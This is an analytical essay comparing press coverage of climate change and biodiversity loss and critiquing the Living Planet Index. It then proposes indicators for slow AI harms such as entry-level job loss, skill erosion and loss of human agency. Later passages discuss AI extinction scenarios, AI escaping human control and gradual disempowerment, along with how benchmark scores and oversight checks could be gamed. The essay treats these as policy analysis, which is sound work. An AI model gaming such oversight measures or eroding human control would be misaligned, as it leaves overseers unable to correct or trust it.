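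In *Our House Is Burning* (2018), Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues searched twelve newspapers from the United States, Canada and Britain published from 1991 to 2016. Their search terms for climate were "climate change", "global warming" and "IPCC", the panel that reviews climate science for governments. Their terms for biodiversity were "biodiversity", "ecosystem services", "endangered species" and "IPBES", a newer panel that does the same for biodiversity. They also counted scientific papers worldwide and public research grants in the United States and Canada.

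| Measure | Climate change | Biodiversity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in scientific papers, after 2006 | 1,725 | 672 | 2.6 |
| Yearly growth in research funding | $107 million | $45 million | 2.4 |
| Newspaper articles, 1991–2016 | – | – | 3.3 |
| Newspaper articles, 2016 | – | – | Up to 8 |

Until 2000, the newspapers covered biodiversity loss and climate change about equally. Climate change then began to get more coverage, and the gap kept widening after 2003. Research papers on climate change only began to pull ahead of those on biodiversity in 2006, so a surge of climate research cannot have opened the gap in news coverage, though it may have helped to widen it.

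The search terms probably exaggerate the difference. A report on dying bees may use none of the four biodiversity terms, and Legagneux and colleagues acknowledge that their count missed a lot of pollinator coverage. They got similar results with other terms, such as "mass extinction" and "invasive species", but a reporter writing about bees might not use those either. The Guardian, one of the twelve newspapers, has since changed its style guide to prefer "wildlife" to "biodiversity", according to DW's *Urgent biodiversity loss warnings fall flat*, so the same search today would miss even more.

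No published count appears to have updated the comparison, but climate coverage has fallen. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026), which tracks coverage worldwide, reported a 14% drop in 2025. Grist's *The Planet Is Overheating, But You Might Not Know It* reports a 38% drop since 2021. If the ratio of climate to biodiversity coverage was still eight in 2021 and biodiversity coverage has held steady since, the ratio would now be about five, though biodiversity coverage may have fallen too.

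Newspapers cover climate change eight times as much as biodiversity loss, but public concern does not show the same gap. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026) reports that three in four adults worldwide now consider climate change a serious threat to their country, the highest share its poll has recorded. In a 2024 survey of 6,000 people in six countries, biodiversity ranked as the second most pressing global issue after climate change, according to Down To Earth's *DTE at COP16*.

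### Events, victims, causes and institutions

Legagneux and colleagues tested only one possible reason for the gap in coverage, the role of events. They listed 66 conferences, disasters and other events in advance, then looked for months in which coverage peaked. Listed events matched 14 of the 17 climate peaks but only 5 of the 15 biodiversity peaks. This is direct evidence that climate coverage follows events with specific dates. It is weaker evidence that coverage follows disasters in particular, because the events included United Nations climate conferences. Governments can schedule a conference on a slow harm even if it produces no disasters.

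However, an event may not be enough to draw attention. *Discovering the world’s most endangered great whale species* reports that the discovery of Rice's whale did not set off a cycle of news attention.

A less convincing explanation is that the victims of biodiversity loss are mostly not human. Heatwaves and floods kill people and destroy homes, which gives reporters human stories. But Legagneux and colleagues cite research in which species extinction aroused stronger emotions than any consequence of global warming. Climate change also has a familiar non-human symbol, the polar bear. Nobody seems to have tested whether newspapers would cover biodiversity more if they could show people harmed by its loss, so this explanation remains conjecture.

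Another conjecture is that people overlook biodiversity loss because its causes are so varied, including farming, fishing, pollution and invasive species. But greenhouse gases also come from nearly every part of the economy. One difference is that governments can add up emissions in tonnes, but can't add up habitat loss in hectares the same way, because clearing a hectare of rainforest does different damage from draining a hectare of marsh. *Mapping hazards to the global food system* found that biodiversity loss and land-use change both received little attention in policy documents relative to the research on them, while climate change received a lot in both. That fits the explanation, but the two problems differ in too many other ways for this to test it.

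Institutions may matter more. The IPCC is more than twenty years older than IPBES and has more resources. Press interest in climate change took off ten to fifteen years after the IPCC began. If biodiversity follows the same course, its coverage should rise between 2022 and 2027, and a new count of press coverage could check this. But governments opened treaties on both problems for signature at the same summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, so biodiversity had some institutional support before IPBES. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Nature in global governance*, IPBES chair David Obura blames an outdated system of global governance, but that criticism also covers climate, so it cannot explain the gap in attention.

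International targets for climate change and biodiversity differ more clearly than the treaties do. Climate negotiators can sum up their aim as keeping warming to 1.5 or 2°C. For biodiversity, governments adopted the 20 Aichi Targets, which are too many to fit in a headline. A simple target may attract more coverage, but nobody has isolated that effect.

Climate change also had a public argument over whether it was happening. Another hypothesis, from Legagneux and colleagues, is that sceptics and reporters' habit of quoting both sides helped keep climate change in the news but also confused the public.

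Climate change may draw some attention away from biodiversity loss. *Free word association analysis of German laypeople's perception of biodiversity* reports that Germans most often associated "biodiversity loss" with "species loss" and "climate change". Warming does threaten many species, but people who think of biodiversity loss as a climate problem may overlook other causes, such as farming and fishing.

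The remaining explanation is that biodiversity loss consists of many local losses, whereas the atmosphere has one average temperature. A drained pond matters to the people who live beside it but rarely makes the national news. Surveys suggest that people struggle to connect local losses to the global problem. Nearly 90% of Belgians expect biodiversity loss to affect their lives, yet many see it as a problem for future generations or distant countries (Belga News Agency's *Belgians worry about biodiversity loss but see it as distant problem*). In Australia, 54% are very concerned about nature, but 60% think it is in a good or excellent state, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Australia’s New Nature Media Centre Shines Light on Biodiversity Loss* (2026).

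The lack of a single global quantity is probably not the whole problem, because biodiversity has had a headline number since 1998, two years before the gap in coverage opened.

### A 73% decline that is not a loss of 73% of animals

That number is the Living Planet Index, which the conservation organisation WWF devised as a communication tool and publishes every two years with the Zoological Society of London (ZSL). WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 across 35,803 monitored populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. ZSL's *Living Planet Index* warns that the index "is not a census of all wildlife".

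The index averages proportional changes and does not count animals. If each population's final size divided by its starting size is r, the geometric mean of n populations is

average ratio = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose one population falls from 100 to 10 and another rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The ratios are 0.1 and 1.1, and the square root of their product is about 0.33. That is a 67% fall, even though the total number of animals rises from 1,100 to 1,110.

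The average can also understate a loss. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022), which its editors updated in October 2026, gives the example of black rhinos in Tanzania and Botswana between 1980 and 2017:

| Populations | Total before | Total after | Change in total | Geometric mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 100 → 10 and 1,000 → 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,110 | +1% | −67% |
| Black rhinos: 3,795 → 160 and 30 → 50 | 3,825 | 210 | −95% | −74% |

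The two averages are similar, although one total rose slightly and the other collapsed.

A geometric mean is justified because populations grow and shrink by multiplication, so one that doubles should offset one that halves. But some people misread the result as the share of animals lost. The Guardian's headline about an earlier edition was "Humanity has wiped out 60% of animal populations since 1970". In October 2026, *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (Barrett, 2026) left "average" and "monitored" out of its headline. Its summary restored both words but described a fall in the "average size" of populations, which is also wrong, since the average size in the invented example rises from 550 to 555. *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) kept "on average" in the right place.

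About half of the monitored populations are stable or growing, so for the average to fall, the declines must be larger than the increases or carry more weight. The statisticians give extra weight to regions and animal groups with many species, because most records come from Europe and North America while most species live in the tropics. For 1970 to 2012, the average decline was 20% without the weights and 58% with them, according to *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017).

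### The dispute over extreme declines

A few populations can also dominate the result. If nine populations stay the same and a tenth falls by 99%, the geometric mean falls by 37%. Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, tested how far this affects the real index. The table adds the index team's own tests from 2026, as Our World in Data reports them:

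| Data | Average change |
|---|---|
| **Leung and colleagues** | |
| All 14,700 populations | Fall of more than 50% |
| Without the 354 steepest declines | Slight rise |
| Without a similar number of the steepest increases | Fall of 71% |
| **2026 index** | |
| All populations | Fall of 73% |
| Without the most extreme 10%, rises and falls | Fall of 64% |
| Without populations followed for under 10 years | Fall of 40% |

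Leung and colleagues concluded that extreme declines were concentrated in about 1% of populations, and that 98.6% showed no overall trend. They still found widespread declines among birds and freshwater mammals in the Indo-Pacific, and less certain declines among reptiles and amphibians elsewhere. A single average hides the declines in these places, which may need help most.

Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022), in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, objected that removing steep declines while keeping steep increases is bound to make the trend look better. The 2026 test supports this objection, since removing extremes at both ends leaves most of the decline in place. They also argued that Leung's method, which uses year-to-year changes, would fail to detect global warming because the average yearly rise of 0.008°C is so small compared with the usual fluctuations. Leung and colleagues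 replied that pooling thousands of populations solves this problem, and that they could have detected an average fall of 0.2% a year if all the populations had shared it.

Short records are the more serious weakness. Suppose a stable population has three animals, and miscounting makes it seem to grow from three to five in one survey and shrink from three to one in another. Both errors are two animals, but the ratios are 5/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 0.75. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) use this example in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* to show how the index can record a 25% fall when nothing has changed. They conclude that the index overstates the decline, not that wildlife is doing well.

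The scientists who run the index responded in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* that discarding weak records creates a different bias. Toszogyova and colleagues' approach would remove 79% of the land populations from the American tropics but only 18% of those from Europe and northern Asia. Tropical species are often faring worse, so the remaining data would understate the losses. The index team also points out that nobody knows the true global trend, so it is hard to prove that the index is too high or too low.

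Both sides have a point. The index is better evidence that many vertebrate populations have fallen steeply than of the size of the average fall. Counts of individual animals, where they exist, are easier to interpret. North America lost 29% of its birds in 48 years, according to a study that Loreau and colleagues cite. That is about 0.7% a year, too little for a birdwatcher to notice from one spring to the next.

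### Are AI extinction scenarios like climate change?

In public debate about AI, extinction scenarios may draw more attention than small losses of skill, work and authority, much as climate change draws more attention than biodiversity loss. Extinction is a single global danger that leaders can discuss at a summit and journalists can name in a headline. The small losses happen separately. A hospital may lose diagnostic skill, a law firm its trainees and a town council its habit of questioning software, and there is no common unit for adding these losses up.

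The comparison fails for public concern, because in polls people worry more about jobs and misinformation than about extinction. It might still hold for press coverage, but checking would require a count like the one by Legagneux and colleagues. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that about 10% of coverage in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026, far more than mentioned climate change. That figure includes stories about product launches and share prices, so it is weak evidence of which harms reporters cover. A search for "economic displacement" could also miss a story about a law firm that stopped hiring trainees, just as a search for "biodiversity" can miss a story about bees.

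Human extinction from AI also lacks much of what keeps climate change in the news. Scientists have measured warming for over a century and people have lived through its heatwaves, whereas extinction from AI is a forecast. Unlike fish and frogs, which depend on people to notice their decline, the victims of slow AI harms are human and can vote, strike or sue, provided they know what they have lost.

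Climate change, the better-known problem, causes some biodiversity loss, but with AI the lesser-known harms may cause the better-known one. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, smaller AI harms weaken society until a shock brings about the catastrophe. Campaigners could therefore present lost skills and jobs as steps towards extinction, much as some researchers have proposed presenting biodiversity as part of climate change. Legagneux and colleagues doubt that proposal because most biodiversity loss has other causes. Campaigners on AI would face a similar difficulty, since rules that stop an AI system from escaping human control would not make a law firm hire trainees again.

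## Single indicators that make slow trends visible

A headline indicator is a single regularly published number that stands for a complex trend. The Living Planet Index is one for wildlife, though newspapers often misreport what it means. A simpler kind of indicator records whether something familiar still happens each year. In Princeton, New Jersey, people used to skate on Lake Carnegie every winter. Winters there have warmed by about 4°F since 1970, and the ice is now rarely thick enough. According to Grist, Grace Liu, then a Princeton University student, interviewed longtime residents and found that they had noticed they skated less but did not necessarily connect this with climate change.

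### Temperatures or ice

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slow warming seems more serious when people see a record of freezing instead of a record of temperatures. The 799 participants were told about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of about 80 years of average winter temperatures. The others saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two data sets to have equally strong trends.

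SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports that people who saw temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 out of 10 on average, while people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The gap was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would rate the impact higher than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had seen no temperatures.

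A second experiment used records from five real lakeside towns. According to SciCommBites, it had 235 participants, with average ratings of 6.7 in the temperature group and 7.8 in the lake group. But Hewitt's *How to break through climate apathy* reports that the lake group also learned about the decline of skating and ice fishing, so some of the gap may come from sympathy for the lost pastimes. In the fictional town, too, only the lake chart showed the loss of something people enjoyed. A cleaner test would leave out the lake and chart only whether each winter's temperature was above or below a fixed level.

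### Why steady warming can look like a jump

Liu, Snell and colleagues used computer modelling and a further experiment to argue that yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change. The illusion is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below zero, that winters vary with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that their mean rises from −3°C to +1°C over 80 years. The chance of ice is the share of a bell curve that lies below zero:

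| Winters | Mean temperature | Chance of ice | Frozen winters expected, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | −3°C | 93% | 15 |
| 17–32 | −2°C | 84% | 13 |
| 33–48 | −1°C | 69% | 11 |
| 49–64 | 0°C | 50% | 8 |
| 65–80 | +1°C | 31% | 5 |

The mean rises by one degree with each row, but the chance of ice falls by 9 percentage points at first and by 19 later. Early on, the lake fails to freeze about once in 15 winters, which looks like a fluke. By the end, it freezes in fewer than one winter in three. Someone glancing along 80 such marks may see two periods, one with ice and one without.

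Yes-or-no data also provide less evidence against a sudden jump. An analyst could compare the gradual warming in the table with the best-fitting single jump, which comes after winter 48. The temperatures would typically favour gradual warming by about 150 to 1, but the yes-or-no record of ice would favour it by only about 10 to 1.

In the further experiment, with about 400 people, 73% of those who saw the lake record perceived a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more about when the change happened. In both groups, people who perceived a change rated the impact higher. This fits the proposed explanation, but people who already thought the impact was large may have been more likely to see a change.

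### When a yes-or-no chart misleads

The question has no correct answer, so neither 7.5 nor 6.6 is the more accurate rating. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist that "we are not hoodwinking people", since both charts show the same trend. That is fair with regard to the amount of warming, but a viewer who concludes that the climate suddenly shifted is mistaken and might look for a cause in the wrong decade.

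The chart also depends on where the threshold lies. If the mean had risen from −11°C to −7°C, the lake would have frozen almost every winter and the chart would have shown no change. Maine's lakes have on average 20 to 25 fewer days of ice than in the 1850s, according to Inside Climate News' *For Maine's Lakes, Shorter Ice Seasons Mean Loss of Water Quality*, but a lake could lose that many days and still count as frozen.

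A single reading can mislead too. Science News' *Cold hard truths on climate change* reports that Lake Champlain froze in 2026 for the first time in seven years. Someone who looked only at that winter might conclude that the problem was over, but in the example above, ice would still return about three winters in ten.

A yes-or-no display is most informative when the threshold itself matters, as freezing does to a skater, and when people see the whole record. Publishing the underlying measurements beside it would help show changes the display misses. Adding them wouldn't necessarily cancel the display's effect, which persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures.

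It is less clear whether such displays change what people do. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account, leaves that question to future work. In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey mentions a study in which highlighting rising temperatures in red increased support for climate action among liberal viewers. Support is closer to action than a rating of impact is, but it is still self-reported.

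### The Keeling curve and the ozone hole

Two famous scientific pictures seem to support the findings of the lake experiments. The Keeling curve is a continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii. It began in 1958 at about 315 parts per million and has since passed 420. Governments signed their first climate treaty 34 years after the first reading, and emissions have mostly kept rising. The curve is close to ideal as a measurement, since it has a long baseline and no government can alter it by changing a definition, but this was evidently not enough to produce quick action.

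The ozone hole looks more like the lake. Ozone over Antarctica thins gradually towards the middle of the affected region, but scientists define the hole as the area below 220 Dobson units, so every place is either inside or outside it. British researchers reported the loss in May 1985, satellite images followed within months, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

The evidence that the image caused the treaty is mostly this sequence of dates, and other dates weaken the case. The United States had banned the responsible chemicals from most aerosol sprays in 1978. Governments had signed a framework treaty on ozone in March 1985, before the British paper came out. The research flights that firmly linked the hole to those chemicals were still under way in the weeks before the protocol was signed. Ozone was also an easier problem, because few companies made the chemicals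 and substitutes were expected soon. The image may have made governments act faster, but nobody can tell by how much.

### Four tests for an AI indicator

An AI indicator has to pass four tests. It should move when the harm does (validity), and there should be readings from before the harm began (a baseline). It should also separate AI from other causes (attribution) and be hard to improve without reducing the harm (resistance to gaming). The closest equivalent to a frozen lake might be whether a law firm took on any trainees this year. That would be vivid, but it would miss a fall from eight trainees to one. These are more sensitive candidates, one for each harm:

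| Harm | Indicator | How it could worsen without more harm | How it could miss growing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic displacement | Employment of young workers in exposed occupations, relative to others | Graduates prefer other growing occupations | AI reduces hiring equally everywhere |
| Epistemic degradation | Performance without AI among people who use it | People drop skills they no longer need | The test leaves out the skills that are fading |
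| Loss of agency | Share of consequential decisions made without human review | People hand over decisions they are glad to lose | Reviewers approve whatever the AI recommends |

### A monthly number for entry-level jobs

Only the first of these is published regularly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the payroll company ADP run the Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment each month by age and exposure to AI. When it launched in 2026, it covered 25,000 firms that in November 2022 had employed 4.6 million workers it could classify.

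A change of sign in a headline figure can mislead. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2% lower in June than a year earlier, and 0.1% higher in July. A reader who checked only whether these jobs were growing would have missed that the gap between them and the least exposed occupations widened from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, because growth in the least exposed occupations rose from 0.6% to 1.1%.

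The dashboard is timely, and it is hard to game because firms keep payroll records to pay people. Attribution is its weak point. The lab describes the figures as correlations in a sample that represents neither the whole labour market nor all of ADP's clients. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that, with its broadest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab thinks earlier declines probably had other causes. A chart that starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 therefore encourages readers to attribute too much of the decline to AI.

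Employment totals also don't show what employers are doing. A hiring freeze, a decision not to replace people who leave, and a round of layoffs can all reduce employment by the same amount, though they hurt different people. Meng and Chen call for records from employers on recruitment, replacement and separations, linked to whether each employer uses AI.

### Testing people without their assistants

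Researchers could turn the experiments in which people suddenly lost access to GPT-5 into a survey. Each year, a new random sample of people would solve problems without AI and report how much they normally use it. To detect a fall of 0.05 standard deviations between two years with 80% power, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each sample. Reusing questions from tests given before 2022 would provide a baseline that can no longer be collected.

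The choice of skills matters more than the size of the sample. Some skills can fade without disempowering anyone, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so a test of whether people can check a claim against its sources would measure disempowerment better than a test of long division. Schools might drill pupils in the published questions, so the organisers would have to keep some questions secret and reuse them over the years.

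Scores could fall for other reasons, such as pandemic school closures. If scores fell faster among heavy users of AI than among light users, that would suggest that AI was a cause, but weaker students may also come to rely on it most. Following the same people over several years would help show whether the heavy use or the weak scores came first.

### When a reviewer approves everything

An indicator of human review needs a definition of "consequential decisions", perhaps those on loans, benefits, hiring, medical treatment and prison. It also needs a definition of "review", which an organisation could easily exploit by having an employee click "approve".

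Suppose two lenders each plant 100 known errors among their AI system's recommendations. The first lender's staff review every case, but they are hurried and catch 5% of the errors. The second lender's staff carefully review a random 40% of cases and catch 90% of the errors in those cases.

| | Decisions without human review | Planted errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| First lender | 0% | 95 of 100 |
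| Second lender | 60% | 64 of 100 |

The first lender looks perfect when signatures are counted but does worse at catching planted errors. Planting errors is more work than counting signatures, but it would show whether the reviewers still have any influence. Regulators would have to plant the errors themselves, without warning, because lenders could otherwise tell their staff when to be careful.

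### Capability and delegation are not harm

One well-known measure that might already seem to make slow trends visible is the "time horizon" that METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, publishes for each model. The horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

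The time horizon measures capability, mostly in software and research. METR warns that doubling it does not double the amount of work that AI automates, and that a model with a given horizon cannot simply take over all shorter tasks, since some need success rates of 98% or more. The number would be the same if nobody used the model. The harm can also come from short tasks. Drafting a romantic message takes a person minutes, and some users who had Claude do it later regretted it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so a company could raise its score noticeably by training its model on similar ones.

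Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" measures delegation. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. The August estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise could reflect a loss of human control or good management of a fast assistant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore reports separately on how well people oversee AI agents' actions, which is closer to the question of agency. A second Anthropic series, which tracks how much autonomy users give Claude (Anthropic, 2026), has the same limitation, because people can grant autonomy wisely or carelessly.

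Outsiders can only partly check such numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

A single number may be inadequate even for pacing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares Anthropic's own figures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could use that stage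 to make its models much more capable without changing their pretraining loss.

### Proposals to measure disempowerment directly

No widely accepted measure tracks the erosion of human agency, according to Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their approach draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, and looks at coalitions. An invented board of five shows why coalitions matter. It decides by majority, and AI systems take over its seats one at a time:

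| Seats held by people | Human share | Groups of three people who can win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 |

The human share of seats falls by the same amount each time, but the number of winning groups falls much faster and reaches zero while people still hold two seats. From then on, people can win only if an AI system votes with them. A government that tracked only the share of seats would get no warning of this. Real institutions are harder to score, because people who keep their votes may still follow an AI system's advice.

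*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deals with advice. Its index is

disempowerment = value the person could attain alone − value expected with the adviser

and it judges both values by the person's original goals. If someone could have reached 70 points alone and can expect 60 after taking advice, the index is 10. If the advice helps them reach 80, it is −10, so heavy reliance on a good adviser does not count as a loss. But nobody can observe how the same person would have done alone, and the paper leaves for later work the case in which the adviser changes what the person wants. Randomised trials could estimate the first value for groups, though not for an individual.

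*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores society as a whole from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence). It acknowledges that the score doesn't show who holds the influence or which decisions people can still contest. A dictatorship run by a few people with obedient AI systems might score well while leaving almost everyone powerless.

The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and social life. But *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that adoption figures do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. Programmers who have AI write all their code, for example, may have gained control over what they build. Kulveit and colleagues saw this problem early, and their research priorities include distinguishing AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence, as *AI Researchers Must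 Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. A survey could ask programmers to explain, change or reject code that AI had written for them, and count how many still could.

### Two alarms out of three

Every candidate indicator fails at least one of the four tests, so there is a good case for using several. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes this case for research inside AI companies, where different measures can make up for each other's weaknesses and companies could share the most sensitive ones only with governments or auditors.

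Combining indicators can make warnings much more reliable. Suppose that three indicators of job displacement each give a false alarm in 10% of years and detect a real problem 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and a government acts only when at least two of them signal a problem, false alarms fall to about 3% of years and detection rises to 78%. All three must measure the same harm, because a fall in reading skills isn't evidence for or against a fall in hiring.

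The errors of the three indicators are unlikely to be fully independent. A recession would reduce graduate vacancies, the replacement of staff who leave, and young workers' employment, so warnings from all three would be little more informative than a warning from one. At least one indicator should therefore compare firms that have adopted AI with similar firms that have not, because a recession affects both.

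## Is low concern a bias or a reasonable expectation of adaptation?

Better indicators could show how fast a harm is growing, but people who see them might still stay calm because they trust schools, employers and governments to adjust in time. Some people who worry little about AI probably reason this way, and they may be right.

### When low concern is an error

Low concern is a mistake if it rests on a belief about the harm that the evidence does not support. The people in WHO's survey who thought antibiotic resistance threatened only regular users of antibiotics were wrong. Anyone who treats layoff announcements as a full count of the jobs lost to AI makes the same kind of mistake. Low concern is also a mistake if it leads to priorities that conflict with a person's own values. For example, a doctor may care a lot about being able to find tumours unaided and still never practise without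 the AI.

Feeling little fear is neither of these errors. People insure their houses against fire without feeling much fear of it, and Loewenstein and colleagues argued that fear depends more on how vivid a risk is than on how probable it is. A voter who knows the evidence on AI and hiring but worries more about the rent has not made a mistake. A bad outcome would not prove that people had been biased, because a well-founded expectation can turn out wrong.

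To apply this test, researchers would have to ask people what they expect to happen, what they think others will do about it, and how much they would mind the result. Polls mostly ask how worried people are. From those answers, researchers would learn little about someone who expects AI to eliminate many jobs, as most Americans do, but thinks new ones will replace them.

### Past alarms about machines and work

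History offers some reason to expect adaptation. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) describes more than two centuries of worry about machines. The economist David Ricardo at first thought machinery benefited everyone, but by 1821 he had decided it was "often very injurious" to workers. Mass unemployment did not follow. Early machines could do only a few of the things people do, factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created new industries. The children of handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators.

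Later warnings also proved wrong. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years, 2% of the world's workforce might be enough to produce everything people wanted to buy. Thirty years later, it still takes far more than 2%.

This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment, but it does not show that adjustment was painless. Factories rapidly wiped out the handloom weavers' trade after 1815. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that English wages rose by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or less than 0.4% a year. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. The economy adapted partly because a new generation replaced the weavers. Similarly, American towns recovered from competition with Chinese imports, but many of their former factory workers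 did not.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on this delay in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that British workers gained little from industrialisation for about a century, while their hours grew longer. In their account, the later gains came because workers organised and won the vote, and because employers adopted technologies that gave people new tasks. If they are right, anyone who expects workers to benefit from AI is assuming that somebody will fight for those benefits. Mokyr and colleagues emphasise new jobs and products instead. Unions, voting rights and new industries all expanded over the same decades, so the timing does not show which explanation is right.

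Mokyr and colleagues called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, because future machines might reason, read and make quick decisions. AI systems now do much of this, which weakens the best explanation for why the earlier fears did not come true.

### A bet on five metals

Optimists often cite a 1980 bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, and the economist Julian Simon. Simon bet that the prices of five metals, adjusted for inflation, would fall over ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07.

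Critics reply that Simon was lucky with the dates. Economists later calculated the bet's outcome for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. Simon also declined a second bet, on trends such as global temperature, saying that they did not measure human welfare directly.

Even if Simon won fairly, we could infer little from his win about most creeping risks, because metals have prices. When copper runs short, its price rises, and anyone who can find more or use less makes money. This mechanism is weaker for jobs. If experienced lawyers became scarce, their pay would rise and firms would have a reason to train juniors again, though several years late. When people stop checking sources or making their own decisions, no price rises to prompt a correction.

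### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters may also forget that people react to danger. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, defines "sleepwalk bias" as the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. Schubert's examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K computer bug.

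Schubert suggests two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings about what will happen unless somebody acts.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that a prediction can make itself false. Suppose that governments act only if experts put the chance of a disaster above 50%, and that action cuts the chance from 70% to 10%. If the experts say 70%, governments act and the chance falls to 10%. If they say 10%, governments don't act and the chance stays at 70%. No single figure can be right, so the experts should give one figure for if governments act and another for if they don't.

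Low concern can be self-defeating, because a problem may never be dealt with if everyone expects someone else to deal with it. Schubert makes a similar point about optimistic predictions. Expecting adaptation is therefore much more reasonable when the person expecting it can say who will act and why they would want to.

Schubert gives examples and does not measure how common the bias is. Readers replied with disasters that people failed to prevent, including the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert then listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

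- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is hard to observe, or people are unsure it will happen.
- It is not salient enough to override more immediate concerns.
- Conflict or free riding prevents cooperation.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Slow AI harms avoid only the first of these conditions by definition. Gradual loss of agency probably meets the next three, since people can barely observe it, rarely campaign about it, and may lose out to competitors if they refuse to delegate. Job loss is easier to observe because economists publish monthly figures, but a firm can still leave it to competitors to train juniors.

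### Slow adoption and slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect enough time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained within its control. They argue there, and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Deployment is slow because companies have to build products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. In their view, each step gives people a chance to intervene, even if AI's capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

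Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this makes the effects predictable. They observe that the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most people, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. They also acknowledge they should have made it clearer that society needs resilience against diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

Their argument is strongest for employment, where firms must reorganise before they can replace many people. It is weaker for skills and personal decisions, since a student, for example, can have a chatbot write an essay without waiting for the school to change anything. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point about criminals in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, noting that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption.

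Slow institutions can also delay the remedy. The guide's own example of a barrier to adoption is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An organisation that takes decades to install better equipment may take just as long to introduce a safeguard.

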